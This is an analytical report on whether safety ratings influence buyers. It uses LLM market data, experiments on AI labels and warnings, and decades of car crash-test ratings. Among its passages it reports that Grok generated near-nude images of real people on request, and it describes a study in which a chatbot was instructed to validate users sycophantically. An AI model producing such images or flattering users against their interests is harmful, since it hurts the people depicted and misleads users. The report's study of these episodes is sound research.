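Developers on OpenRouter change models often enough that a safety rating could plausibly influence their choice. Demirer and colleagues found that the ten leading models of December 2025 handled about 60% of the platform's tokens, though none had existed in February. Aubakirova and colleagues found that even the most loyal groups of new users they identified, early adopters of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, shrank by about 60% within five months.

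Larger companies seem to switch models less often. Demirer and colleagues also examined customers of Microsoft's cloud service and found that more than half used a single model in any given month. Most of those that used several still sent over 90% of their work to one. The researchers think companies try other models mainly as an experiment. Some of the turnover on OpenRouter was also between versions of the same series, since a new Sonnet model from Anthropic mostly took users from the previous Sonnet.

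Developers switch models quickly, so raters have little time to influence their choice. *Demand for LLMs* (2025), an earlier analysis of OpenRouter data, found that use of a new model rises rapidly and settles within weeks. DeepSeek V3.1 handled 97.5 million OpenRouter queries in its first four weeks, all before CAISI published its evaluation. A safety rating published two months after a release will come too late for most developers deciding whether to try that model, though it may reach them in time for the next one.

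Price changes show how strongly developers can respond to information they see while choosing a model. OpenAI discounted two of its three GPT-5.6 models between 27 July and 14 August 2026. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily use of the discounted models rose to 13.8 and 5.6 times earlier levels, while use of the full-price model rose to 1.1 times. The full-price model is a rough comparison group, so the discounts probably caused most of the increase. Nearly a third of those who tried a discounted model kept using it.

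Estimates of price sensitivity can differ greatly depending on the comparison. Aubakirova and colleagues compared different models and found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use. Demirer and colleagues compared the same model across hosts and found that a 10% price cut was associated with slightly more than 10% more use. The first comparison understates the effect of price because better models tend to cost more and attract users anyway. Comparing the sales of safe and unsafe models would present the same problem.

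Sellers have responded to this pressure by cutting prices. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest GPT-5.6 model by about 80%. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) described customers at the time as much more interested in price than before and Chinese models as a source of pressure. DeepSeek's success gave OpenAI an obvious reason to lower its prices but gave no company an obvious commercial reason to make its models safer.

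### Grok and the sexualised images

In January 2026, Grok produced large numbers of near-nude images of real people at the request of users on X, which led to investigations in several countries. Its share of US chatbot use still rose from 14% in December to 17.8% in January, according to figures from the research firm Apptopia, reported in Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026). Common Sense Media, the family ratings group, gave Grok its worst rating, "Unacceptable", in late January, too late to affect that month's figure much.

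Apptopia's percentages seem to describe how use was divided among ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, not across the whole market. ChatGPT had 52.9% in January and Google's Gemini 29.4%, so with Grok the three add up to slightly more than 100%, which leaves nothing for Claude, Meta AI or any other chatbot. The same is true of the figures for January 2025. Grok gained on the other two, but its share of all chatbot use must have been lower than Apptopia's figure.

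Grok was already growing, which can account for some of its rise in January 2026 but probably not all of it. Its share was 1.9% in January 2025 and rose by an average of 1.1 points a month over the next eleven months. In January 2026 it rose by 3.8 points, more than three times the earlier average.

Nate Elliott, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, suspected that promotion on X was the biggest reason for Grok's growth. X put Grok in its navigation bar and included premium access in some subscriptions. Promotion fits the long rise through 2025 very well but explains the sudden jump less well, unless X also promoted Grok harder in January.

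The harmful feature may have attracted users. Republic World's *Musk’s Grok Chatbot Falls Behind as ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Surge Ahead* (2026) attributes much of the surge to that feature and cites data from the app-tracking firm AppMagic. Grok had more than 20 million downloads in January and 8.3 million in April, after xAI had restricted the feature. An xAI executive said in February that users had generated 6 billion images in 30 days, though that total includes harmless ones.

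The later fall in downloads supports this explanation without proving it. Some countries banned or restricted Grok, which would have cut downloads regardless of what users wanted. Publicity also faded, and people who had installed the app in January had no need to install it again in April, so downloads can fall even while total use rises. X's first curbs applied to Grok's account on the social network, and Reuters found in early February that the separate chatbot would still make such images. If the feature was the main attraction, app downloads should have held up until xAI restricted the chatbot too, and then dropped quickly. Testing this would require daily figures rather than totals for January and April.

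The downloads might also have fallen because the scandal put people off. Republic World reports that 0.174% of 260,000 Americans surveyed paid for Grok in the second quarter of 2026, compared with more than 6% for ChatGPT, and that 7% of companies in another study actively used Grok. These numbers are low, but without equivalent figures from before January they don't show that anyone left, because Grok may never have had many paying customers.

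I doubt the scandal mainly drove people away, at least at first, because Grok's share rose sharply while the coverage was at its height.

The images mostly harmed people who were not using Grok, so users could enjoy the feature without being harmed themselves. For users who wanted such images, a warning that Grok lacked safeguards was a reason to use it.

DeepSeek may have gained users by rarely refusing requests. Aubakirova and colleagues found that role-play, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two-thirds of its use on OpenRouter, and many of those users probably disliked refusals. A safety rating can therefore move some buyers toward less safe models, and total sales will reflect only the net effect.

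### ChatGPT, Claude and the Pentagon

The boycott of ChatGPT began with a dispute about military uses of AI. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and talks between the two broke down in late February 2026. OpenAI then announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon. Uninstalls of the ChatGPT app jumped, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's US App Store.

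The ChatGPT episode is the clearest of the three cases of users leaving a product because they disapproved of its maker. The deletions closely followed the criticism, and people who left could switch to a similar product with a free version. The comparison was also simpler than most safety ratings offer, because two well-known companies were on opposite sides of one question.

Even so, publicity also helped Claude. Earlier that month, Anthropic had advertised it with Super Bowl commercials that mocked the arrival of adverts in ChatGPT. The dispute then kept Claude in the headlines for days. Some of the new users may have had no strong view about the Pentagon and just been curious about a chatbot they had not heard of before.

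App Store rankings and uninstall counts also make a boycott look larger than it is. The rankings reflect recent downloads, not total users. Most Americans who wanted ChatGPT already had it, so Claude could overtake it in new downloads while remaining far behind in users. Few people uninstall the app on a normal day, so a large percentage increase in uninstalls can still mean a small number of users. Someone who deletes the app may also keep using ChatGPT in a browser, or reinstall the app a week later.

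This makes it hard to say how long the effect lasted. ChatGPT kept a large paying audience, since a survey cited by Republic World found that more than 6% of Americans were paying for it in the second quarter, after the boycott began. Among the businesses in Ramp's data, OpenAI's share was still growing in July, when it rose by 0.23 percentage points and Anthropic's rose by 1.1. Lasting goodwill from February might explain part of that difference, but it might equally come from Claude's popularity with programmers. Ramp's data also covers businesses, which are different customers from the people who were deleting a phone app.

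A long-term decline in ChatGPT's share would not show that the boycott worked either, because the decline started earlier. In Apptopia's three-way comparison, ChatGPT's share fell from 80.9% to 52.9% in the year before the Pentagon deal. To measure the boycott's effect, a researcher would need a comparison group, such as similar people who had not heard about the deal.

Users were reacting to a news story about which uses of AI a company would allow, and they had no safety grade to respond to. OpenAI's contract did not change how well ChatGPT refused harmful requests or followed instructions. OpenAI said the contract contained limits similar to the ones Anthropic had wanted, but ordinary users could not check this, and many acted on their impression of the two companies.

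## What do experiments show about choosing safer AI?

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned safety grades to competing AI products and recorded which product people chose. Such an experiment would avoid the confounders that make the DeepSeek, Grok and ChatGPT episodes hard to interpret. The closest experiments examine the effects of grades for energy use or accuracy, guarantees about personal data, and warnings about flattery. A few measure what people choose or pay, while others measure only what people say they would choose or how they feel about a product.

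### Grades shown at the moment of choice

The closest match is an experiment with energy labels. Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, asked 365 British adults to pick one of two AI models and then use it. Both models had the same made-up name, but one was rated five stars out of five for performance and the other three. In the group that saw only the stars, 4.7% picked the three-star model. A second group also saw energy grades in the style of the European appliance label, with an F for the five-star model and a B for the three-star one, and 39.3% of that group picked the three-star model.

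This is a large effect on actual behaviour. In the first section's logit example, it would mean adding about 2.6 to the three-star model's utility, compared with the 0.5 assumed there. Most of the harm from energy use falls on other people, as it does with some safety risks. Some users will evidently give up apparent quality to reduce that harm.

However, participants had little at stake, because they earned £1 for about ten minutes whichever model they picked, and nothing depended on how good its answers were. They also saw little about each model besides its stars and grade, so they could hardly miss the label. If only one buyer in ten noticed the label, and those buyers responded as strongly as the participants did, the three-star model's share would rise from 4.7% to 8.2%.

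Participants didn't know that both models were GPT-4o mini. Those who picked the "efficient" model were less satisfied, with a median score of 5.33 against 6.00 for those who picked the other. Klesel and Messer think these participants expected worse answers and so perceived the answers as worse. But participants chose their own model, so those who picked the efficient one may have been harder to please to begin with. If expectations are the cause, a model with a high safety grade and a middling performance grade could disappoint customers even if it works well.

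In a simulated market, accuracy scores helped people avoid poor AI systems but did not make them delegate to AI more often. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) gave participants a series of tasks, such as spotting fake hotel reviews. In each round, participants could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems, some of which were poor. Some participants saw an accuracy score, while others saw no information about the systems. The score improved people's choices enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems.

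Another group saw both the accuracy of each system and the quality of its data, in a market where poor systems were common. These participants could identify systems that were right 90% of the time, but they delegated only about 58% of their decisions and lost around 20% compared with delegating everything. A rating can therefore change which system people choose when they already want to use AI, without persuading reluctant people to use it.

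Accuracy is easier to sell than safety because a wrong answer hurts the person who relied on it. Participants in this market could also judge a system after using it. Erlei and colleagues note that their quality scores left out alignment with human values.

### What users say they would pay

The largest of these choice experiments was about data handling. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Each made six choices between two hypothetical subscription plans and could decline both. The plans varied at random in monthly price, whether people reviewed the conversations, whether the company trained its model on those conversations, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

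Zou estimated how much each feature raised or lowered a plan's utility:

utility = b(review) × review + b(training) × training + b(ads) × ads + b(price) × price + random taste.

Each feature counts as 1 if the plan has it and 0 if it doesn't. As in the first section's worked example, dividing a feature's coefficient by the price coefficient, such as b(review) / b(price), gives the price rise in dollars that would put the typical user off a plan as much as the feature does.

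Zou found that users would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers out of their conversations, and $15.24 for highly sensitive tasks. The $11.20 would result if, for example, human review lowered utility by 0.56 and each extra dollar lowered it by 0.05, since 0.56 divided by 0.05 is 11.2. Users would pay $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to stop the company training on their conversations.

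These are stated preferences, since nobody paid anything. Only 32% of ChatGPT's users and 18% of Gemini's were on a paid plan, so many participants were putting a price on a feature of a product they use for free. Zou also excluded the "neither" choices when estimating the values, so they describe people who would take one of the plans. Price was the main reason for 38% of choices, more than any other feature. Zou works for a private company, Profound, which is another reason to want an independent replication.

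Even taken at face value, the figures measure only what people would pay for privacy features that benefit the subscriber. They do not measure what anyone would pay for a model that is less likely to deceive its users or help a stranger build a weapon. Still, it is discouraging that participants put a low value on keeping their words out of training. Zou's explanation is that people mind a human reading their words much more than a model learning from them. If buyers discount harms they find hard to picture, they may pay little for alignment too.

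A medical experiment dealt more directly with safety. *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, a 2026 study led from the Mayo Clinic, asked 340 American patients to compare labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. The team varied eight pieces of information across 16 pairs of labels and asked patients which device they would trust more and which they would be more likely to use. Regulatory approval, high accuracy, checking by the patient's own doctor, and evidence of added value each made patients 13.3–17.9% more likely to accept a device. Information about how the maker managed safety problems mattered less.

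Regulatory approval works somewhat like a pass-or-fail safety rating, so the result suggests that patients will respond to a simple verdict from an authority. It is weaker evidence that they don't care how a company manages safety. Only some labels mentioned approval, but every label described some form of auditing, in which the maker either looked for problems in advance or reacted to them. Patients may have found either type reassuring. The labels also showed no prices, so the experiment cannot show what patients would give up for approval.

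Two newer choice experiments on chatbots will not show whether safety affects customers' choices, because neither registered plan lists safety as an attribute. *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services* (Lee and Yang, 2026), a study of American adults, varies the type of provider, performance, access and monthly fee. *How Much Are AI Chatbots Worth to Students?* (Benedetti and Blasco, 2026) varies price, accuracy, privacy, usage limits, subject area and image features.

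### Bids with real money

One experiment did make people pay for a guarantee. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), 610 people played a shopping game in which 50 coins were worth $1. A standard basket of products earned 20 coins. A basket personalised by AI earned 35, but the player had to share personal data, which might leak to a pricing algorithm and cost the player 30 coins later in the game.

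Players then bid between 0 and 30 coins for a label that guaranteed no leak in the next round. The computer drew a random price from the same range, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the label at that price. Players do best under this rule by bidding exactly what the label is worth to them, because their bid affects whether they buy but not what they pay. If they bid more, they could overpay, and a lower bid could lose them the label at a price they would have accepted.

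No player should have bid more than 15 coins, the difference between the two baskets, because anyone could avoid a leak by taking the standard one. But people who had used the personalised AI bid 17.7 coins on average, or about 35 cents, and those who had not used it bid 13.6. The researchers had predicted that users would bid less, since users had already shown they could tolerate the risk. They conclude that people will pay, and even overpay, for credible guarantees.

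The bids are weaker evidence for this than they appear. The best bid for a non-user was 15 coins, which was also the middle of the permitted range, so people who had no idea what the label was worth and bid near the middle would have produced much the same average. Bids were also similar in a version of the game with no leak, where a lottery decided who lost the 30 coins, so players were mostly paying to avoid losing money rather than for privacy itself.

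Players' reactions to an actual leak are better evidence that they cared about privacy. Those who learned that their data had leaked raised their bids by about three coins on average, while those who had lost the ordinary lottery did not. Most buyers of a risky AI system will never have this experience, so safety ratings may influence them less.

The same experiment suggests that a precise rating could sometimes increase the use of a risky product, because an uncertain risk seems to have deterred people more than a known risk in the middle of the same range. When players knew that the chance of a leak was 30%, about half used the AI, whether or not their data was at risk. When they knew only that the chance was between 10% and 50%, 34% of those sharing details such as age and income used it, compared with 56% in the lottery version.

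Buyers of AI products are unlikely to get a guarantee as good as the one in this experiment. The label was always right, players had no reason to doubt it, and the loss it prevented was immediate and easy to calculate. Real safety grades can be wrong, and the harms they estimate may come years later or fall on somebody else.

### Trust and warnings

Earlier studies of AI labels mostly measured whether the labels made people trust AI. In a study with 478 participants, *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) found that calling a car's AI "trustworthy" made people see it as easier to use and more benevolent, but did not significantly change their judgments of specific driving scenarios. Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, describe mixed results from other trust labels. Higher trust doesn't necessarily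 mean that a label works, because an accurate rating should lower trust in an unsafe product.

In Zou's survey, 76% of Claude's users placed it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of people who had heard of it but did not use it. Zou concludes that users come to trust Claude through experience, but acknowledges that people who already trust it may be more likely to start using it. Experience would also be a poor basis for trusting its data handling or alignment, since subscribers can't judge either from use.

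A warning label can lower people's trust in a chatbot without protecting them from its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take their side. One group saw no label, and a second saw a banner stating that the chatbot was AI. A third group's banner added that the chatbot might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". A fourth group's banner included both statements and said that this behavior had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

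The plain AI notice had no detectable effect. The two explicit warnings made people trust the chatbot less and see it as less objective. They also slightly lowered people's stated likelihood of using it again, by 0.15 and 0.11 standard deviations. The larger drop means that a randomly chosen person who saw that warning would be less inclined to return than a randomly chosen person who saw no label about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect.

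None of the labels detectably changed how strongly people believed they had been in the right, or how willing they were to apologise and make amends. But the experiment doesn't fully rule out a small benefit. Ibrahim and colleagues had set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect that would matter, and the margins of error for both explicit warnings extend to about 0.2 for people's belief that they were right.

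Sycophancy is the attribute in these experiments closest to alignment. But every participant used the same chatbot, so nobody could switch to a franker one, and the only evidence about demand is what participants said about returning to it. The warning did little to protect people who kept talking to the chatbot. If that holds outside the experiment, a bad sycophancy rating will protect users mainly by getting them to switch products or getting the developer to fix the model.

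### Stated concern and actual choices

People often express more concern than they act on. More than 80% of users in Zou's survey were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60% didn't know whether their assistant was trained on what they wrote.

Zou argues that people are held back more by a lack of knowledge than by a lack of concern, which would suggest that ratings could help. Users who knew their assistant's training policy had adopted 0.34 more protective measures, out of five, than otherwise similar users who did not. Each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with only 0.17 more measures. But the survey took place at a single time, and users who look for privacy settings are likely to discover the training policy in the process. Telling other users about the policy might therefore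 change their behaviour much less.

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared what people said was important in an AI model with how they rated real answers. They reanalysed PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, in which 1,396 people first scored the importance of several qualities. Safety averaged 80.5 out of 100, fourth of the seven qualities in the analysis, behind helpfulness, factual accuracy and fluency. Participants then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models, usually several answers to the same prompt.

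People rated an answer 5.56 points higher out of 100 when it was one standard deviation longer than its rivals, and 2.14 points lower when it had one standard deviation more refusals and disclaimers. Cautious phrases, such as advice to seek professional help, raised ratings by 0.05 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. People who gave safety a high priority did not clearly favor caution more than other people did.

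The apparent gap between what participants said they valued and how they rated the models was partly due to the way safety was measured. Participants did not see answers with more cautious phrases as any safer, so Chen and colleagues tried a second measure, based on how safe other participants had judged each model's answers to be. On this measure, people who prioritised safety did give higher ratings to safer models, but the difference was less than one point out of 100 for each standard deviation in how highly they prioritised safety.

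People's stated concern for safety was reflected in their ratings, but they rewarded models for appearing safe. They did not agree closely about which models appeared safe. When the researchers split the participants in half and compared the two halves' views of the models, the correlation was 0.35 for safety, the lowest of the seven qualities, and 0.83 for fluency. An outside grade could give buyers more reliable information, but PRISM's participants never saw one. They were also rating single answers from models that are now three years old, not choosing a product to use over time.

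Chen and colleagues found that knowing people's stated priorities barely helped predict which AI answers they preferred. A predictive model that ignored individual differences correctly identified which of two answers a person had rated higher 65.8% of the time. Adding each person's stated priorities, combined with others' perceptions of the AI models, changed accuracy by 0.02 percentage points. A developer that learns from a survey that its customers value safety is therefore little better able to predict which answers they will prefer.

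## Did crash-test ratings change which cars people bought?

Cars offer much better evidence than AI does on whether safety grades change purchases, because car safety grades have been published since 1979 and sales records show what people bought. Buyers seem to respond modestly to the grades. The most careful estimate is that a safety award raises a model's sales by about 11%. Carmakers' response is easier to see, because they redesigned their cars to do well in the tests.

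### How a crash becomes a grade

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, first published crash-test results for cars of the 1979 model year. In the early years NHTSA crashed about 37 new vehicles a year into a fixed barrier at 35 miles per hour, using dummies to measure the forces on the head and chest. In 1994 it began summarising the results as star ratings. Liu, Ranjan and Shiller (2020), in *Are Coarse Ratings Fine*, reproduce the original scale, on which five stars meant a chance of serious injury of 10% or less, four stars meant 11–20%, and one star meant 46% or more. NHTSA later added ratings for side crashes and rollovers, and made the ratings stricter in 2011.

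The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit funded by car insurers, has run its own tests since 1995. It grades a car's performance in each one as good, acceptable, marginal or poor. In the side test, a 1,500 kg barrier hits the car at 31 miles per hour. The car's structure is graded good if the pillar behind the driver's door stops at least 12.5 cm from the centre line of the driver's seat, but only acceptable if it stops at 12.4 cm. IIHS grades the injuries to the dummies in a similar way and adds demerits for each grade below good. A car with six demerits or fewer gets a good grade for the whole test, and one with 34 or more gets a poor grade. Models that do well enough across all the tests win a Top Safety Pick award. IIHS changes the award's requirements most years.

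NHTSA's stars appear on the window stickers of new cars, according to *A market systems analysis of the U.S. sport utility vehicle market*, so buyers can see them in the showroom. IIHS awards appear on car-review websites and in the winning carmakers' advertisements. Both organisations' frontal grades are comparable only between cars of similar weight, although weight affects how well a car protects its occupants and how much it endangers everyone else.

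### What dealers reported

Dealers reported the sharpest sales increases. In August 2012 IIHS published the first results of a new test, in which a quarter of the car's front hits a barrier. The Volvo S60 was one of only two midsize luxury or near-luxury cars to get a good grade. Volvo dealers reported selling 41% more S60s in the week after the results came out than in the week before, according to IIHS's *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings* (2013).

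IIHS ran a second survey after it published results for small sport utility vehicles in May 2013. The Subaru Forester did best, and the Jeep Patriot was one of five models rated poor. *Effects of Small Overlap Frontal Crash Test Results on Vehicle Sales* (Cicchino, 2013) gives weekly sales for 261 Subaru dealers and 269 Jeep dealers.

| | Week before | Week after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subaru Forester | 1,243 | 1,422 | +14% |
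| All other Subarus | 2,727 | 2,975 | +9% |
| Jeep Patriot | 426 | 419 | −2% |
| All other Jeeps | 1,888 | 1,906 | +1% |

The Forester's rise is unlikely to be due to chance, but sales of other Subarus rose by 9% in the same week. The second week included the Saturday of Memorial Day weekend, when many American dealers hold sales. If a promotion explains the 9%, the good grade added only about five percentage points to the Forester's sales, but it added more if the publicity made people think better of every Subaru. Jeep's sales were flat, which suggests that the holiday did not raise every brand's sales, though Subaru's dealers may have offered bigger discounts.

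The dealers' other answers are even weaker evidence. Interviewers telephoned them one to two months after the announcement and asked whether more customers had been mentioning safety. Among Subaru's representatives, 93% already knew about the good grade, which could easily have affected how they remembered what customers said. IIHS also had an interest in the result, since it awarded the grades and paid for the survey. Its president, Adrian Lund, summed up the findings as "Safety sells". Also, a comparison of two weeks cannot distinguish extra sales from sales that would otherwise have happened a month later.

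The Patriot's poor grade had no visible effect on sales, but the car sold in such small numbers that normal weekly variation could have hidden a 10% fall. Only 14 of the 275 Jeep dealers interviewed could recall a customer who had second thoughts because of the crash tests. Only 38% of Jeep's representatives had heard of the grade before the interview. Dealers have good reason to tell customers about a good grade, but no reason to mention a poor one.

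In *Crash Test Dummies*, Pruitt and Hoffer (2004) studied IIHS crash tests broadcast nationally on NBC's *Dateline* and found that the broadcasts changed neither the cars' market shares nor their makers' share prices. They suggest that the way the tests were presented may have been at fault, and that the results may have mostly confirmed what viewers already believed about which cars were safe.

The share prices are less informative than the market shares. If a model accounts for 5% of a company's sales and a good grade raises that model's sales by 10%, the company sells only 0.5% more cars, which investors could reasonably ignore. The unchanged market shares are harder to reconcile with the dealers' reports. This may be because most viewers of a television programme are not about to buy a car, whereas a dealer can show an award to someone who is.

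### What an award adds to sales

A car that does well in crash tests may also be newer, better made or more heavily advertised than its rivals, which could also raise its sales. Duong and Scott (2025), in *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race*, avoid much of this problem by using changes in IIHS's requirements. In 2017, for example, a car with poor headlights could win a Top Safety Pick, but in 2018 it needed headlights rated at least acceptable. A car could therefore lose its award without becoming less safe.

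Duong and Scott applied this idea to registrations of new cars in Texas, for model years 2015 to 2019. In simplified form, they estimated

log(sales) = b × award + effects of each test result + effects of model, city, make and year + chance,

where award is 1 for a Top Safety Pick and 0 otherwise. Because the equation includes the result of every individual test, b measures the effect of the award itself on cars that performed equally well. They estimate b at 0.11, or about 11% more sales. For the average model, this would raise its share of the market from 0.6% to about 0.66%.

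The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from almost nothing to about 25%. It also includes the effect of any extra advertising by carmakers and dealers after an award, so it does not show how many buyers would have responded to the award alone. Including that effect is reasonable when asking whether ratings change sales, because advertising is one way buyers learn about ratings. Duong and Scott also compared cars just above and just below NHTSA's cut-off for five stars. The five-star cars appeared to sell 12–14% better, but the data were too poor to rule out chance.

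Liu and colleagues found a much larger figure in national sales from 2013 to 2017. In one of their simpler models, an IIHS award was associated with roughly 36% higher sales. That model controlled for price, size and recent redesign, but not for individual test results. Cars often win their first award after a redesign, and a redesign good enough to win one may also improve the car in other ways that buyers like. Duong and Scott's lower figure is therefore a more credible estimate of the award's effect.

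IIHS also publishes a separate grade for each type of crash test. Liu and colleagues found that buyers responded to the award, but that a car's average grade across these tests had no detectable effect on its sales after accounting for the award.

### Would a finer score help?

An award treats a car that barely qualifies the same as one that far exceeds the requirements. Liu and colleagues estimated what would happen if buyers saw a precise score instead. They first related driver deaths between 2005 and 2017 to measurements from the crash tests, such as how far the cabin collapsed, and used this to predict each model's death rate with an average driver. They then converted the death rate into a score:

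score = (9.95 − death rate) / (9.95 − 7.88).

Death rates here are quarterly driver deaths per million vehicles. The average car without an award had a rate of 9.95 and scores 0, and the average car with one had a rate of 7.88 and scores 1. The safest model, with a predicted rate of 5.54, scores 2.13.

Finally, Liu and colleagues put this score into a model of demand, a more elaborate version of the logit model in the first section that lets buyers' tastes vary with traits such as education and whether they have children. When they replaced the award with the score in the model, sales of some cars with an award fell by up to half, and sales of some cars without one rose by up to half. Driver deaths per car fell by 7.4%, or by 5.2% if carmakers adjusted their prices. The second figure is smaller because makers of cars that turn out to be less safe cut prices to keep their customers.

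Giving the same number of awards to the cars with the best overall scores would have cut deaths by 3.8%, about half of the 7.4%, without a finer scale. Under IIHS's rules, a car can lose an award by missing one requirement even if it is safer overall than a car that barely meets them all.

The simulation probably overstates the effect of a finer score. It assumes that buyers would care as much about a one-point difference on a numerical scale as they do about whether a car has an award, yet the same buyers appeared to ignore the more detailed grades that IIHS already published. The estimate of 1,850 lives saved a year in the United States also assumes that carmakers would not change their designs, and it would apply only once new cars had replaced all those already on the road.

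### When buyers think about safety

A report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, examined how people used safety information in the mid-1990s. The available surveys suggested that buyers first choose a type of vehicle based on how they plan to use it, their budget and their other preferences. Safety then mostly helps them choose between models of that type. A family that needs seven seats may pick the safer of two minivans, but a rating is unlikely to persuade them to buy a saloon.

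This would limit the effect of any rating, but it suits crash tests fairly well. Frontal grades can only be compared between cars of similar weight, and buyers at this stage are often choosing between such cars. Surveyed buyers also wanted safety information early in their search, not only in the showroom. By the time they read a window sticker, they may already have rejected the safest suitable car for another reason.

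Many drivers also see little need for the information. At the time, a fatal crash occurred about once in every 4,300 years of average driving, and most drivers thought they drove better than average. Some people in NHTSA's discussion groups said they trusted federal law to make every car safe. Legal minimum standards can therefore reduce interest in a rating, even when the products that meet them differ greatly in safety.

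### How carmakers responded

Scores in NHTSA's frontal test improved markedly after the agency began publishing them, and the National Academies report that the largest gains came in the early 1980s. The government didn't start phasing in a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts until model year 1987, so publicity is a plausible cause.

Carmakers' response to IIHS's 2012 test is better documented. At first, the average car's grade was marginal. Carmakers then changed the structure of 97 models, and by 2016 three-quarters had earned a good grade. However, IIHS tested only the driver's side, so carmakers mainly strengthened that side. When IIHS began to grade the passenger's side in 2017, the cars it tested averaged 2.3 on a scale from 1 (poor) to 4 (good), compared with 3.4 on the driver's side.

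Liu and colleagues found another sign in the side-crash results that carmakers were designing for the test. Some measurements clustered just on the better side of the cut-offs between grades, and the clustering at the cut-off for a good grade was stronger in 2015 than in 2005. Protecting people better than the top grade requires doesn't improve a car's rating.

Designing cars for a test is a particular problem if the test does not resemble most crashes. About 98% of frontal crashes in the United States happen at speeds below the 35 miles per hour of NHTSA's test, according to *A market systems analysis of the U.S. sport utility vehicle market*. The paper cites an earlier simulation suggesting that a slower test could reduce serious injuries on the road.

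A good rating can repay the cost of a redesign. Liu and colleagues estimate that recognition as a safe car was worth about $48 million to the typical model over its first two years on sale, before subtracting fixed development costs. The value was less than $17 million for a quarter of models and more than $128 million for another quarter, so carmakers have much more reason to pursue a good rating for some models than for others.

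As cars improved, their ratings showed top-grade crowding, in which so many products earn the best grade that it no longer helps buyers choose. By 2013, virtually all new cars got a good grade in IIHS's original frontal test, as Cicchino notes, and most cars that NHTSA rates get four or five stars. IIHS has responded by making its tests harder. In The Autopian's *A new crash test is kicking automakers' butts*, IIHS spokesman Joe Young says that most new vehicles now do well in the side test and the 2012 frontal test. A newer version of the original frontal test, which adds a dummy in the back seat, still produces a range of results.

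### Zero stars and five stars in India

In 2014 Global NCAP, a non-profit based in Britain, gave zero stars to five car models sold in India. Modi reported in *Car sales growth drives over failure in crash test* in May 2016 that sales of the Ford Figo and Tata Nano had since grown and sales of the Maruti Suzuki Alto were flat. Sales of the Hyundai i10 and Volkswagen Polo had fallen, but many i10 buyers had moved to the newer Grand i10, and Volkswagen was facing a scandal over diesel emissions. Amit Kaushik of JATO Dynamics, a car research firm, thought the ratings might affect exports and some city buyers but had no impact on the mass market.

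These sales figures do not show that Indian buyers were indifferent to safety. All five models got zero stars, so the ratings gave buyers no reason to choose one over another. Carmakers also disputed the tests, which Global NCAP ran at 64 km per hour when the upcoming legal standard was 56. Buyers who had heard this argument might have doubted that zero stars meant much, especially since airbag makers were among Global NCAP's partners.

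Later reports say that safety helps sell cars. In *India's top five Global NCAP five-star-rated cars sell over 900,000 units*, Dalvi (2022) calls a strong rating a "sales catalyst". But the total of 905,405 cars sold doesn't show how many would have sold without the five-star ratings.

India's government introduced its own programme, Bharat NCAP, in 2023, and two Indian companies have done particularly well in it. By April 2026 Tata had ten models with five stars for both adult and child protection, and Mahindra had five, according to Dhar (2026) in *BT Explainer*. eAuto's *Domestic Automakers Lead in Five-Star Safety Ratings and Expand Market Share* reports that their combined share of the passenger vehicle market rose to 27.73% in the last nine months of 2025. The ratings may have contributed to this rise, but so may new models and prices, and nobody appears to have separated these effects.

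The change in the cars on offer is clearer, though the ratings exaggerate it. Hore (2026), in *Report Card of BNCAP*, found that 21 of the first 24 cars tested got five stars for adult protection, and asks whether carmakers have made their cars safer across the board or just learned to pass the test. Bharat NCAP is voluntary, so a carmaker with a weak model can avoid a bad grade by not entering it. The number of tested cars on sale had risen to 37 by November 2026, according to Singh's *Every car crash tested by Bharat NCAP so far*. A buyer comparing two of them will often find that both have five stars, and could learn more from which cars have no rating. Regulation also improved Indian cars during this period, since the government had announced in 2015 that it would require airbags.

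### Do better-rated cars protect people?

IIHS researchers examined 12 years of federal records and found that drivers of cars with good crash-test grades were much less likely to die in serious frontal crashes than drivers of cars with poor grades, according to Insurance-Canada.ca's *Crash Tests are Good Predictor of what will Happen to Occupants* (2004). Pruitt and Hoffer found that insurance claims for injuries also closely followed the ratings among cars of the same class.

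Part of the difference in death rates between cars with and without an IIHS award comes from the drivers. People who care about safety may both choose a well-rated car and drive it more carefully. Liu and colleagues estimate that driving habits alone made drivers of cars with an award about 22% less likely to die. The whole difference in death rates is about the same size (21%, from 9.95 without an award to 7.88 with one), so it is poor evidence on its own that the award identifies safer cars.

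The estimate for driving habits may be too high. Liu and colleagues inferred it from what the award still predicted after they adjusted for measurements from two of the crash tests. But the award also depends on other tests, such as roof strength, so some of the 22% could be protection they did not measure. The crash measurements are better evidence that the cars themselves matter. Several measures of damage to the cabin or the dummy predicted driver deaths even among cars with the same award status, and buyers probably did not know about those measurements.

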